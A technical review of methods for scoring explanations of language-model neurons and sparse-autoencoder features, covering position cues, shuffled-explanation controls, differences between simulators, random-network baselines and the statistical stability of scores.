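| Best position for each feature, chosen using the true activations | 0.171 |
| True average activation of each text (η) | 0.166 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, with another feature's explanation | 0.019 |
| Best single position for all features | 0.015 |
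| Jev, with another feature's explanation | 0.013 |
| Centre token | 0.003 |

Position is now almost useless unless a predictor can look up the best position for each feature separately. Jev beat even the best position on 38 of the 49 features, and 0.285 of its 0.331 score came from the within-text part, so it was mostly picking out the right tokens. Llama also used the explanations but did no better than the best position for each feature. Jev's training data are secret, and it may have trained on OpenAI's files, which have been public since 2023. Prior exposure is less of a concern here because nobody had published these activations before.

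The two rows that use another feature's explanation are the shuffled-explanation control. The scorer gets the same texts and questions, and only the explanation is wrong. Its score must then come from something other than the explanation, such as how the items were constructed or a general habit of expecting activations on unusual words. EleutherAI had included a scorer with random explanations in its 2024 plots. The control also works for detection. On Neuronpedia's crops, Jev's balanced accuracy was 0.803 with the right explanations and 0.504 with shuffled ones.

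This control covers cues that nobody has thought of, while an explanation-free rule tests only for the cue it uses. Feng and colleagues showed the limits of such rules by hiding a code word in each of the two sentences of an inference item. The two words together revealed the label, but neither did alone, so a model given only one sentence could do no better than guess.

A similar combination could pass both checks on centred crops without using the explanation to choose a token. Suppose a scorer uses the explanation only to decide which texts are relevant, then always predicts the ninth token. In the earlier example with 20 activating texts, it would score 1, while the centre rule alone scores 0.89. With shuffled explanations, it would pick the wrong texts and score close to zero. Cutting the texts at random removes this shortcut, which neither check can do.

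### Do the cues change which features score well?

When a rule scores well without reading the explanation, it shows that a scorer could have ignored the explanation, but it doesn't show that any scorer did. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether inference models ignore part of their input. They chose items that were likely to contain giveaway wording, kept that wording, and rewrote the other part of each item so that the correct label changed. A model trained on the flawed data got between 75% and 90% of the new labels right for seven of the eight kinds of change, and 42% for the other. It had learned to use the whole item most of the time, even though the data often didn't require it.

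The stored fuzzing runs contain very few items where judging only by whether the centre token is marked would give the wrong answer. Across 50 features, Chen found 11 activating texts with an unmarked centre token, and three language-model scorers each correctly accepted 9 or 10 of them. All three also rejected the 5 false items with a marked centre token. There is no sign that the scorers relied on the centre mark, but 16 items are too few to rule it out.

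The scorers tended to do better on features where the rule of counting marks also did better, with rank correlations of about 0.3. The scorers may have been using the number of marks, or both they and the rule may do better when a feature fires sharply on one or two tokens.

Chen preregistered a test for simulation. The position cue would count as harmful if Jev's scores on Neuronpedia's crops correlated more strongly with the centre rule's scores than with Jev's own scores on natural texts. Over 49 features, the rank correlations were 0.512 with the centre rule and 0.732 with the natural texts, so the test did not show that the cue reorders features. However, random error alone would have lowered the correlation with the natural texts only to about 0.9, so some reordering is still possible.

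The test was also not very sensitive. When Chen ran it on artificial mixtures of the centre rule's scores and the natural ones, it detected harm only when the centre rule had a weight of 0.6 or more. The real data covered only one scorer and one autoencoder.

Jev's average score fell from 0.478 on the crops to 0.331 on the natural texts, and 44 of the 49 features scored lower on the natural texts. Part of the drop may be unrelated to the cue, because the natural texts were longer and half of them were random, compared with a fifth of the crops. Length is probably not the main reason, since Jev's score stayed high on the joined passages, which averaged 74 tokens.

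Researchers also use scores to choose between explanations of the same feature. Chen's data were too noisy to settle whether crops and natural texts favor different explanations. Chen scored 105 explanations of the 49 features, and the crops and the natural texts agreed on the best one for 36 features, but two halves of the same set of texts disagreed about as often as the two sets did. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* found similar instability when ranking features. The ten or twenty features with the highest simulation scores on one random draw of texts overlapped with those from another draw about as much as chance would predict, so a ranking this unstable can be wrong even when no cue affects the scores.

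The crops did the clearest damage when Chen trained a scorer on them. A small language model learned to predict which tokens fire from the explanations and texts of 360 features, and it scored 0.526 on 100 new features. The same model trained without explanations scored 0.438, or 83% as much. On natural texts the first model's score fell to 0.193, a loss of 63%, compared with 31% for Jev. These results didn't meet the criterion for a shortcut that Chen had set in advance, because the first model kept only 12% of its score when given a blank explanation. But it had never seen a blank explanation in training, so the version trained without explanations is the fairer comparison. Training a simulator on centred crops risks teaching it to rely on a token's position instead of the explanation.

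### Repairs for the other cues

The natural texts are the only full repair that Chen built and tested, and they remove only the position cue.

Chen derived a fix for fuzzing from the formula for mark-only rules but did not build it. Each false item would be marked at the same token positions as a randomly chosen activating text of the same length for the same feature. A mark on the centre token would then be equally common in true and false items, as would any given number of marks, so every rule that uses only the marks would have an expected balanced accuracy of 0.5. If there are equal numbers of true and false items, the experimenter can give each true item's marks to exactly one false item, which makes the balanced accuracy exactly 0.5 rather than 0.5 on average. Nobody knows yet how language models would score on such items. False items from texts on unrelated topics would still be easy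 to reject.

The text cue is harder to remove, because any test that mixes activating texts with random ones will have differences between texts. Reordering OpenAI's files would stop the rule that predicts the first five from working, but η would stay at 0.288. Chen addresses this by reporting the within-text correlation r_w next to the usual score.

Chen also proposes printing, beside every published score, the score on the same items of the best rule that doesn't read the explanation. On OpenAI's files, GPT-4's 0.160 would appear beside 0.227. On the natural texts, Jev's 0.331 would appear beside 0.015 for the best shared position. A rule that treats all tokens in a text alike could score at most 0.166 there.

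## The same explanations under different simulators

On Chen's natural texts, Jev scored 0.331 and Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.194 with the same explanations and texts. A simulation score depends on the simulator as well as the explanation, so a low score doesn't always mean the explanation is bad.

For example, in the earlier six-token fragment, "Either in 1999 or June 2003", the unit fires on the two years, and the explanation "years" scores 0.985 if the simulator marks both. A weaker simulator that misses 2003 would lower the same explanation's score to 0.76.

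A simulator can also score well without help from the explanation. Suppose the explanation is "important details" and the simulator tends to predict activations on numbers. It would mark the two years and score 0.985, even though the explanation doesn't mention years. Simulators can also interpret vague wording differently. The explanation "dates" scores 0.70 if the simulator counts "June" on its own as a date, and 0.985 if it doesn't.

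If the simulator's errors are random, their effect is easy to calculate. Let a be the true activations, t the predictions that a perfect reader would make from the explanation, and s the simulator's predictions. If s equals t plus errors that are unrelated to both t and a, then

r(a, s) = r(a, t) × r(t, s)

The score is the product of two factors, the quality of the explanation and how well the simulator follows it. A score of 0.4 could come from a good explanation and a mediocre simulator (0.8 × 0.5) or a mediocre explanation and a good simulator (0.5 × 0.8).

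A weak simulator probably shrinks the scores of subtle explanations the most, because similes are harder to find in a text than years. It could therefore change the order of the scores. If the second factor were the same for every explanation, all scores would shrink in proportion and their order would stay the same. Researchers could measure the second factor with the neuron puzzles that Bills and colleagues built, because r(a, t) is 1 for a puzzle's correct explanation.

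### Larger simulators get higher scores

OpenAI varied the size of the simulator in its 2023 study. According to Atkinson and Feucht, larger models simulated neurons better, but they still did worse than people.

Paulo and colleagues later gave the same explanations of autoencoder features to three models. The table shows the median scores.

| Scorer | Simulation | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
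| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.33 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.29 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Claude was better than Llama 70B only at simulation. Llama 70B seems to be good enough for the yes-or-no answers that the other two tests require.

Simulation scores also agreed more closely with fuzzing and detection scores when Claude was the simulator. On 100 features, the rank correlation rose from 0.69 to 0.75 with fuzzing scores and from 0.31 to 0.38 with detection scores. Less noisy predictions would raise these correlations, so Claude's higher scores probably reflect better simulation.

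The choice of simulator mattered about as much as the choice of explainer. When Paulo and colleagues compared explainers, the median simulation score was 0.26 for explanations by Llama 8B, 0.29 for Llama 70B and 0.30 for Claude. Explanations written by people scored 0.36. A difference of 0.03 or 0.04 between two studies is therefore weak evidence about their explainers unless both used the same simulator.

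### Jev, GPT-4 and Llama on 400 neurons

Chen's October 2026 study includes a larger comparison, on 400 neurons from GPT-2 XL. Every simulator got the explanations GPT-4 wrote in 2023 and the texts OpenAI used for scoring. GPT-4's predictions are the ones OpenAI published.

| Simulator | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Jev, choosing from ten levels | 0.197 |
| Jev, choosing from four levels | 0.191 |
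| Jev, choosing from two levels | about 0.18 |
| GPT-4 | 0.160 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.125 |
| Laya, multilingual version | 0.012 |
| Laya, typed-decisions version | 0.000 |
| Jev, with another neuron's explanation | 0.017 |

Laya is an open family of small decision models, which choose between given options as Jev does. Both versions of Laya got the same inputs as Jev. Neither did detectably better with the right explanations than with shuffled ones, so someone who used only Laya would have concluded that GPT-4's explanations were worthless.

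Llama's average was lower than GPT-4's, but it scored higher on 182 of the 400 neurons, and the difference between the two models was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). Llama has 8 billion parameters, while Atkinson and Feucht mention an estimate of about 1.75 trillion for GPT-4. The models also differ in age and training, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

The way the experimenter asks the question matters too. In a separate test on autoencoder features, Chen's usual question to Jev included the token and its position number. When Chen left out the token and gave only the number, Jev's average fell from 0.502 to 0.341. Jev could still look up the token in the text, but it evidently often failed to do so. (The texts in that test had a position cue, so the scores themselves are too high.)

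Jev scored higher than GPT-4 on 256 of the 400 neurons. The average lead was 0.037 with a standard error of 0.0061, so the differences for individual neurons had a standard deviation of 0.0061 × √400, or about 0.12. Changing the simulator therefore changed a typical neuron's score much more than it changed the average. Given the spread of each simulator's scores, a standard deviation of 0.12 implies a correlation of about 0.8 between Jev's scores and GPT-4's. The two sets of scores broadly agree on which neurons have good explanations, but two neurons with similar scores could easily switch order under the other simulator.

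### Where Jev's lead comes from

Of Jev's lead of 0.037, only 0.010 came from the within-text part of the correlation and 0.027 came from the between-text part.

One reason is that Jev's predictions differed more from text to text. In the earlier formula for splitting the score, the between-text part is proportional to η̂, which measures how much of the variation in the predictions lies between texts. It averaged 0.393 for Jev and 0.296 for GPT-4. All else equal, Jev's higher η̂ would make the between-text part about a third larger. It would shrink the within-text part, which is proportional to √(1 − η̂²), by only about 4%, because that factor falls from 0.955 to 0.920.

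A simulator can therefore improve its score by raising its predictions throughout a relevant text. Suppose a neuron fires on the names of chess pieces. A simulator that predicts 2 instead of 0 for the other words in a chess report gets those words wrong, but its score may still rise because texts about chess have higher average activations than other texts. Jev's ten levels include "a very faint, incidental connection" and "a weak connection", which may encourage such predictions.

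Jev also chose the right texts slightly more often than GPT-4 and was slightly better at picking tokens, with a within-text correlation of 0.165 compared with 0.143 for GPT-4.

Jev's lead disappears in rank correlation, which compares only how the tokens rank by activation. Jev averaged 0.074 and GPT-4 averaged 0.083, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.051). When Jev chose from four levels instead of ten, GPT-4's lead was significant.

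Rank correlation and the usual correlation can disagree because the usual one also depends on the spacing between predictions. If the true activations are 0, 1 and 2 and the predictions are 0, 1 and 4, the rank correlation is 1 but the usual correlation is 0.961. When a neuron is nearly inactive on most tokens, rank correlation counts the order of those tokens as much as the order of the peaks, and a one-line explanation contains almost no information about how to order them. The result is good evidence that Jev doesn't order tokens better overall, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 is better at finding the peaks.

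Chen also checked whether Jev had an unfair advantage because it could use the whole text, while GPT-4 could use only the words up to each token. On 100 neurons, restricting Jev in the same way lowered its score only from 0.185 to 0.182. Jev could still have had an advantage if its training data included OpenAI's published files.

Neither this comparison nor the one by Paulo and colleagues includes a frontier model from 2026. Chen planned to test a current language model but did not do so. A stronger model would probably follow subtle explanations better, but it might also have been trained on more of the published test data. Testing it on newly computed activations would avoid that problem.

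### A simulator trained for the task

A general-purpose model needs a long prompt to act as a simulator. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) at the research lab Transluce trained a small model for the task instead. They wanted descriptions of all 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Neurons in this model can have strongly negative as well as strongly positive activations, so each neuron needed two descriptions. For each description, the researchers generated 25 candidates and kept the one with the highest simulation score.

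Their simulator is another copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Given a description and a plain text, it predicts a whole number from 0 to 10 for every token. Because it was trained on this task, the prompt needs no worked examples or "unknown" placeholders. Scoring all the candidates cost $5,174 in computing.

Training the simulator required accurate descriptions, which were exactly what the researchers didn't have yet. They solved this in two stages:

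1. They trained a first simulator on texts from about 2,100 neurons, pairing each text with a randomly chosen candidate description of the neuron.
2. They used the first simulator to pick the best candidate for each of 2,000 newly sampled neurons, and trained the final simulator on those descriptions.

The second stage removes many bad descriptions, but it can also pass on the first simulator's quirks, because those quirks affect which descriptions the final simulator learns from.

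The final simulator gave candidate explanations very different scores. For one neuron, a list of word fragments such as "stab", "LAB" and "CAB" scored 0.86. A description that mentioned capital letters, especially A and B, scored 0.28, and one about technical information scored 0.01.

To validate the simulator, one of the researchers wrote descriptions of 100 random neurons. Choi and colleagues then scored the human and automated descriptions on new texts, using both their own simulator and a much larger Llama model prompted the way OpenAI had prompted GPT-4.

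| Simulator | Automated descriptions | Human descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Trained Llama 8B | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Prompted Llama 70B | 0.38 | 0.34 |

The automated descriptions scored 0.61 with the trained simulator and 0.38 with the other, which was almost nine times as large, so training evidently made more difference than size.

The second simulator was a check on bias. The trained simulator had learned from descriptions like the automated ones, so it might have scored them higher for their style. The prompted simulator had no such training, and the automated descriptions still scored higher with it, but the result was less clear. They scored higher on 65 of the 100 neurons (p = 0.02), compared with 75 (p = 4 × 10⁻⁹) with the trained simulator.

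These results don't show that the automated descriptions are more useful to people. The human writer could revise each description to raise its score with the trained simulator and made about three attempts per neuron, while the automated method chose from 25 candidates. Both sets were therefore partly optimised for that simulator, and the automated method had more chances to find a high-scoring description.

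The validation also didn't compare the simulator's predictions with people's predictions. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that training could teach the simulator links between descriptions and activations that no person would recognise. They suggest collecting people's predictions and training the simulator on those.

A trained simulator can also learn which tokens tend to activate neurons in general, and use this regardless of the description. The small model that Chen trained on centred crops scored well even without explanations. Choi and colleagues used ordinary passages rather than centred crops, so position probably helped their simulator much less. But they did not report scores with another neuron's description, which would show how much of the 0.61 comes from general knowledge about neurons.

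Transluce has since released a second trained simulator, which predicts the activations of features and also grades explanations by correlation.

### Simulators that can already do the task

Poché and colleagues studied how well a simulator can use its own knowledge to predict a classifier's outputs, instead of a unit's activations. Their classifiers labeled texts, for example with the occupation of the person in a biography or the emotion in a comment. In the full version of the test, the simulator got explanations and 20 example texts with the classifier's answers, then predicted the classifier's answers for 20 more texts.

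The researchers chose the texts so that the classifier was wrong on half of them. A simulator that always gave the correct category would therefore score about 0.5. But simulators given only a description of the task and the names of the categories scored above 0.7 on several datasets. Even if they matched all of the classifier's correct answers, they must also have matched more than 40% of its mistakes, since 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. The same texts were probably hard for both the simulators and the classifier to categorize.

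Adding explanations changed few predictions. Scores rose slightly for three of the four simulators, but not for Llama-3.1-8B. Telling the simulator to reproduce the classifier's answers, even when it disagreed, generally lowered the scores.

Very different explanations could also get the same score. To explain how a classifier recognised dentists, one method produced the words "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth, board-certified" as evidence for that category, while another produced "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor, Faculty" as evidence against it. Both methods averaged 0.712 on the task of telling dentists, physicians and surgeons apart.

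Hiding the category names, so that the simulator has to predict "Class_0" instead of "surgeon", prevents it from answering from the biography alone, but an explanation can then score well just by revealing which category each label stands for. Poché and colleagues demonstrated this with an explanation that gave "surgeon" as the concept behind Class_0. Explanations of this type scored higher than those from every real method, although they contained no information about how the classifier worked.

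Poché and colleagues conclude that the simulators relied mainly on their prior knowledge. The explanations still helped, most of all on hard distinctions such as anger versus annoyance, where prior knowledge was less useful. The simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering. A frontier model might make better use of the explanations, but it would also be better at the classifier's task without them.

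Prior knowledge is a much smaller problem when the simulator predicts activations. Anyone can guess how an occupation classifier will label a dentist's biography, but nothing in the biography shows whether an arbitrary neuron will fire on it. This is why Jev's score fell to 0.017 when it was given another neuron's explanation. In the tests by Paulo and colleagues, random explanations had a median simulation score of −0.02.

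An explanation of a unit can reveal the category without being flawed. If a neuron fires on mentions of surgeons, "surgeons" is the right explanation. The closest equivalent of a leak would be quoting the test texts, which scoring on new texts prevents.

The finding that different explanations can score the same is more relevant. Shuffled explanations are usually about an entirely different subject, so a simulator can pass the shuffling control by using only an explanation's general topic. The explanations "dates" and "years" might still score the same under that simulator. Testing for this requires small changes to the explanation and texts on which the two versions predict different activations.

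Poché and colleagues also recommend using several simulators and reporting each one's results separately. The scores of Jev, Llama and Laya show that this advice applies equally to activations.

### One model as both explainer and simulator

The simulator may make the same mistakes as the explainer, especially if they are the same model. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, which applied simulation to image classifiers, argues that this can inflate scores. Suppose a neuron fires on wolves, but the explainer mistakes them for huskies and writes "huskies". If the same model is also the simulator, it will mistake wolves for huskies again, predict high activations on pictures of wolves, and give the wrong explanation a high score. A person who read "huskies" would expect the neuron to fire on dogs.

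The paper does not measure how large this effect is. Its tests used two versions of the picture-matching model SigLIP, both calibrated against human labels. This reduces the risk but does not remove it, because related models can share mistakes.

For language models, there is little sign that using the same model as explainer and simulator raised the scores much. GPT-4 wrote the explanations of the 400 neurons, but Jev's predictions from them had a higher average correlation with the real activations than GPT-4's did. Llama 70B was the standard explainer for Paulo and colleagues, but Claude was a better simulator. If explanations worked mainly through a code specific to the model that wrote them, an unrelated model should have done much worse. But models learn from similar text, so many may share a misunderstanding that changing the simulator can't rule out. Finding those mistakes requires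 people to make the predictions.

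## Comparing models and dictionaries by their average score

Researchers also average the scores of many explanations to grade a whole sparse autoencoder, whose set of learned features is often called its dictionary. They compare the averages of two dictionaries to judge which is easier to understand.

Training an autoencoder already yields two measurements: how accurately it rebuilds the model's internal state, and how few features it uses to do so. Neither shows whether people can understand the features. In 2023, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, were among the first to apply the scoring method that Bills and colleagues had built for neurons to autoencoder features. Comparisons rely on averages because two dictionaries contain different features, which researchers can't simply pair up. SAEBench now includes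 such an average, and *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) announces the result of a comparison in its title. (A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder but learns to predict a layer's output from its input.)

Comparing dictionaries by their average score requires more assumptions than grading a single explanation. It assumes that a dictionary with a higher average captures more of what the model has learned, and that the difference in scores comes from the dictionaries rather than from how the researchers ran the test.

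### Scoring a network that has learned nothing

Scoring an untrained model is one way to check the first assumption. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on five versions of Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

The versions differ in their weights and embeddings. An embedding is the list of numbers that a model looks up for each token before its first layer.

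| Version | Embeddings | Other weights | Fuzzing scores on Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained | Well above chance |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | Trained | Random | Overlap with trained |
| Re-randomised throughout | Random | Random | Overlap with trained |
| Step 0 | As before training | As before training | Overlap with trained |
| Control | New noise each time a token occurs | Trained | Near chance |

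The re-randomised versions use new weights drawn with the same mean and variance as the trained weights they replaced. This keeps the overall size of the weights realistic, whereas the weights at step 0, Pythia's actual starting point, can differ quite a lot in size. In the control, the word "small" gets a different list of numbers every time it appears, so no feature can respond to it consistently.

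Llama 3.1 70B explained 100 features from each autoencoder and then performed the fuzzing test. The score was the probability that it rated a correctly marked text above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing would give 0.5. Sixteen randomly chosen features of the trained 6.9B model averaged 0.85, while five from the control scored between 0.46 and 0.57. The curves for the three random networks overlapped the trained model's, and the detection results were similar.

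The averages may still differ despite the overlap. The sixteen trained scores have a standard deviation of about 0.11, so the difference between two averages, each over 100 features, has a standard error of about 0.016. A gap of 0.02 or 0.03 could easily go unnoticed, and researchers rank dictionaries on gaps of that size.

The result also depends on model size. Random versions of the 70-million-parameter model scored relatively poorly, and the gap between trained and random models narrowed as the models grew. This fits a 2023 Anthropic result, in which the scores clearly separated a trained one-layer model from a random one. A check that works on a small model may therefore fail on a larger one.

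Heap and colleagues also found a case where good and bad dictionaries for the same model received similar scores. On Pythia-1B, they trained very small autoencoders that could use only four features at a time. These reconstructed the model's internal state much less accurately than standard autoencoders, but their explanations scored about as well.

### Why features of a random network are easy to describe

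Many features of the random networks fire on a single word. The 6.9B versions, for example, have features for "small", "tasks", "papers" and "trainers". An explainer can easily describe such a feature, and a scorer can find the word in a new text without understanding the network.

These features can exist without training because even a random network starts with the same list of numbers for every occurrence of a word such as "small". Each layer adds its own output to that list and passes on the total, so a trace of the original word is still present many layers later. An autoencoder can learn to pick out that trace.

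A simplified version of the argument fits in two lines. Suppose that the input x is a combination of a few active concepts z, each with its own direction in the matrix D, and that a layer multiplies the input by random weights W:

x = Dz + noise

Wx = (WD)z + new noise

The output is still a combination of the same few concepts, but their directions have changed from D to WD. An autoencoder can learn the new directions as readily as the old ones. Real layers also contain non-linear steps, but in toy experiments the outputs of small random networks kept this structure. Those networks sometimes made dense inputs look sparser too, so they may also create some of the structure. Heap and colleagues leave open whether preserving or creating structure matters more in Pythia.

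The high scores are therefore valid, since "the word small" can correctly explain a feature in a random network and predict its activations. But a high average is not evidence that the autoencoder has found something the model learned. A dictionary could also raise its average just by containing more single-word features.

### A measure that did separate them

Heap and colleagues expected a trained model to have more abstract features, so they measured how widely each feature's activation spreads over different tokens. They took the texts that activate a feature most strongly and calculated the entropy

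H = −Σ p_t log p_t

where p_t is token t's share of the feature's total activation. A feature that fires on only one token has an entropy of 0, and the value rises as the activation spreads over more tokens.

In the trained model, the entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers respond less to particular words and more to meaning. In the random networks it was generally lower and did not rise in this way. The control had high entropy in every layer, which shows that high entropy alone is no sign of quality. The examples below come from the 6.9B model. (The published values seem to be rescaled, since they stay below 1 even for features that fire on many tokens.)

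| Feature, as explained by Llama | Version | Layer | Entropy | Fuzzing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The colour "black" | Trained | 4 | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| Numbers used as identifiers | Trained | 16 | 0.41 | 0.96 |
| First parts of surnames | Trained | 20 | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| Word endings | Trained | 24 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Various common words, no clear pattern | Control | 0 | 0.56 | 0.50 |

The surname feature is interesting because it fires on many different tokens, yet one short description covers them well. In the random networks, features that fired on more tokens generally had worse explanations. The trained model had features with both high entropy and a high score, but an average score counts them the same as features for single words.

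Entropy is only a rough guide to abstractness. A feature that fires on "bank" only when the word means a riverbank would have an entropy of 0, even though it depends on context that a random network would hardly represent in a useful form. Heap and colleagues call their analysis preliminary and recommend random networks as a routine baseline, along with better measures of abstractness. They do not claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained models than in random ones.

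Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) reversed this test in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They used trained language models, mainly Gemma-2-2B, and froze parts of the autoencoder at random values. These partly random autoencoders had an interpretability score of 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

These baselines were only partly random. In one, training could move each feature's direction away from its random starting point as long as the cosine similarity between the two stayed at 0.8 or more. Since 0.8² is 0.64, training could determine up to 36% of the direction's squared length. In another, the directions were fixed, but the autoencoder still learned when each feature should fire, which is what an explanation describes. Only the third fixed the pattern of firing in advance, and training still set the threshold and the directions. The small gap is still a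 problem for ranking dictionaries by this score, because it leaves little room for a good dictionary to stand out.

### Scoring features without explaining them

An average score also mixes the quality of the features with the quality of their explanations. In one of the random networks, a feature fires on the word fragment "lat". Llama described it as common nouns, proper nouns or adjectives found in various contexts. The feature is simple, but that description is too vague to predict when it fires, so a low score would be due to the poor explanation.

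Paulo and Belrose proposed scoring a feature's interpretability without an explanation. They consider a feature interpretable if a person can tell the texts that activate it from those that don't, even if nobody can put the difference into words. Their main test is an odd-one-out task with five texts, four that activate the feature and one that activates only other features. The four have their active tokens marked, and the fifth has a similar number of random tokens marked.

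In the 2026 version of the study, the researchers did the task themselves on 105 features from SmolLM2, a model with 135 million parameters. They found the odd text 64% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Their accuracy was 78% when the other four texts came from the strongest tenth of activations. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on about one in seven.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy again agreed closely with people's (rank correlation 0.83), and people generally did better than the model. This suggests that the model wasn't relying on patterns no person could see, since it would then probably have done better than people. Small models are poor substitutes for people, though. Llama 3.1 8B was right only 27% of the time.

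The team also developed a cheaper test based on embedding scoring, with example texts in place of the explanation. For a new text q, the test measures

average similarity of q to activating texts − average similarity of q to non-activating texts

If a feature has a clear meaning, the result should be higher for texts that activate it than for texts that don't. An off-the-shelf embedding model's scores had a correlation of only 0.42 with human accuracy on the odd-one-out task. Further training on the task raised the correlation to 0.78.

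Human accuracy had a correlation of 0.77 with fuzzing, which does need an explanation, and 0.48 with detection. So for these features, leaving out the explanation made little difference to how well the scores agreed with people. The new test still depends partly on explanations, because the researchers trained the embedding model on about 300 features that had scored above 0.7 on both fuzzing and detection.

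The main advantage is that researchers don't have to decide which explainer to use, how many examples to show it or how long its answer may be, so two groups are more likely to test their dictionaries in the same way.

The odd-one-out task would probably not solve the problem with random networks. If a feature fires only on "small", four of the texts have that word marked and the fifth has something else marked. This makes the task trivial even if the network has learned nothing.

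### Measuring whether a score repeats

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* examines the second assumption, that differences come from the dictionaries. The researchers scored features of Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model, while changing one part of the procedure at a time. They used four collections of text, five random samples from the same collection, two explainers, and four wordings of each explanation. Gemini Flash was the scorer throughout.

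Their measure of stability is the one given earlier for detection and fuzzing, the share of the variation that comes from lasting differences between features. Statisticians call it the intraclass correlation, or ICC:

ICC = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within)

Here σ²_between is the variance of the features' true average scores, and σ²_within is the variance of one feature's scores when the procedure changes. By a common rule of thumb, values above 0.75 are good and those below 0.5 are poor.

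By this definition an ICC cannot be negative, but researchers have to estimate it from a sample. With k random draws, the estimate is

(B − W) / (B + (k − 1) × W)

W is the variance of a feature's scores across draws, averaged over all features. B is k times the variance of the features' average scores. If the features do not really differ, chance alone gives their average scores a variance of about W/k, so B is about equal to W and the estimate is close to 0. It falls slightly below 0 when B is less than W.

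An invented example with three features shows what raises and lowers the ICC. Each of the last three rows shows a possible second draw and its ICC with the first draw.

| | Feature A | Feature B | Feature C | Average | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draw | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | – |
| Nearly the same scores | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Different order | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.29 |
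| Every score 0.5 lower | 0.3 | 0.0 | −0.3 | 0.0 | 0.18 |

In the third row, the average is the same as in the first draw, but the best feature has become the worst. Someone looking only at the average would think the test had given the same result. In the last row, the features keep their order, but the ICC is low because every score has changed.

### The results for simulation

The table shows the ICC of the simulation scores.

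| What the researchers changed | Pythia-160M | Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw of texts | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| Collection of texts | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Explainer | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Wording of the explanation | 0.86 | 0.93 |

Rewording an explanation hardly affected its score when the texts stayed the same, which suggests that the score depends on the explanation's meaning more than its exact words. The scorer, Gemini Flash, also wrote the rewordings, which may have made it easier for the model to interpret them the same way. But the ICC on Pythia was still 0.80 when GPT-4o-mini wrote them.

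Changing the texts had a much larger effect. For one Pythia feature, the explainer wrote almost the same explanation, about algebraic equations and variable assignments, after each of the five draws. The simulation scores were 0.25, 0.73, 0.50, −0.01 and −0.18, while the detection score was 0.65 every time. Scores can therefore be unstable even when the explanations are similar.

The ICC across different collections may be low because a feature behaves differently in, say, Wikipedia articles and computer code, in which case its score should differ too. This is unlikely to explain the disagreement between the Pile and C4, which both consist largely of general web text. The average simulation scores on Pythia were similar for the two collections, at 0.71 and 0.67, but the ten best features on each overlapped no more than chance would predict.

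### What the simulation test asked for

The simulation scores in this study differ somewhat from those Bills and colleagues introduced. The paper describes predictions for each token, but in the prompt it prints, the scorer receives an explanation and several texts and must return one number per text. If the researchers used that prompt, their test is closer to a graded version of detection, and its results provide little evidence about how stable token-by-token simulation is.

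It would also help explain why the draws mattered so much. The correlation between two unrelated lists of n numbers varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 1/√(n − 1). If each test had 20 texts, as the study's detection test did, the standard deviation would be 0.23. With 640 independent tokens, it would be 0.04. Neighbouring tokens aren't independent, so the standard deviation for a token-level test is higher than that, but such a test still has much more data.

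Chance can't be the whole explanation, because the average scores changed as well.

| Average simulation score | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Draw 4 | Draw 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.08 | −0.12 |
| Apertus-8B | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.09 | −0.13 |

Each Pythia average covers about 240 features, whose scores have a standard deviation of at most 0.35. If the draws were independent for each feature, the averages would have a standard error of about 0.35/√240, or 0.02, and nearly all would be within a few hundredths of each other. Instead, they differ by up to 0.65 and follow almost the same pattern in both models.

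Something must have affected all the features in a draw together. The procedure may have reused one random seed, so that each draw took texts from the same ranks, in the same order, for every feature. This is only a guess, since the paper doesn't discuss the pattern, but Chen found that a reused seed caused one of the cues in fuzzing items.

The shift lowers the ICC, as in the last row of the invented example. A rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations suggests that removing the shift would raise the ICC for the draws from −0.02 to about 0.12 on Pythia, and from −0.05 to about 0.04 on Apertus. Both values would still be very low, so the ranking of individual features was unstable even apart from the shift.

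### Can averages still rank dictionaries?

The researchers also compared the effect of the procedure with that of the autoencoder's design, using BatchTopK, Matryoshka and standard autoencoders. For simulation on Pythia, they attribute 59% of the variance to the random draw and less than 7% to the design. In an appendix, the figures are 50% for the random draw, 2% for the design and 38% for the collection of texts.

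The appendix percentages for the five sources (draw, collection, explainer, wording and design) add up to about 100%, which leaves nothing for differences between features, so they seem to describe only how the variation divides among those five sources. They also apply to the scores of single features, while a ranking of dictionaries uses averages over many features.

An average score can be reliable even when the scores of individual features are not, because random errors that are independent across features mostly cancel out. On Pythia, the average detection score stayed between 0.61 and 0.63 over the five draws, although the ICC for individual features was only 0.18. A test may therefore be usable for comparing two dictionaries even if it can't identify the best features in either one.

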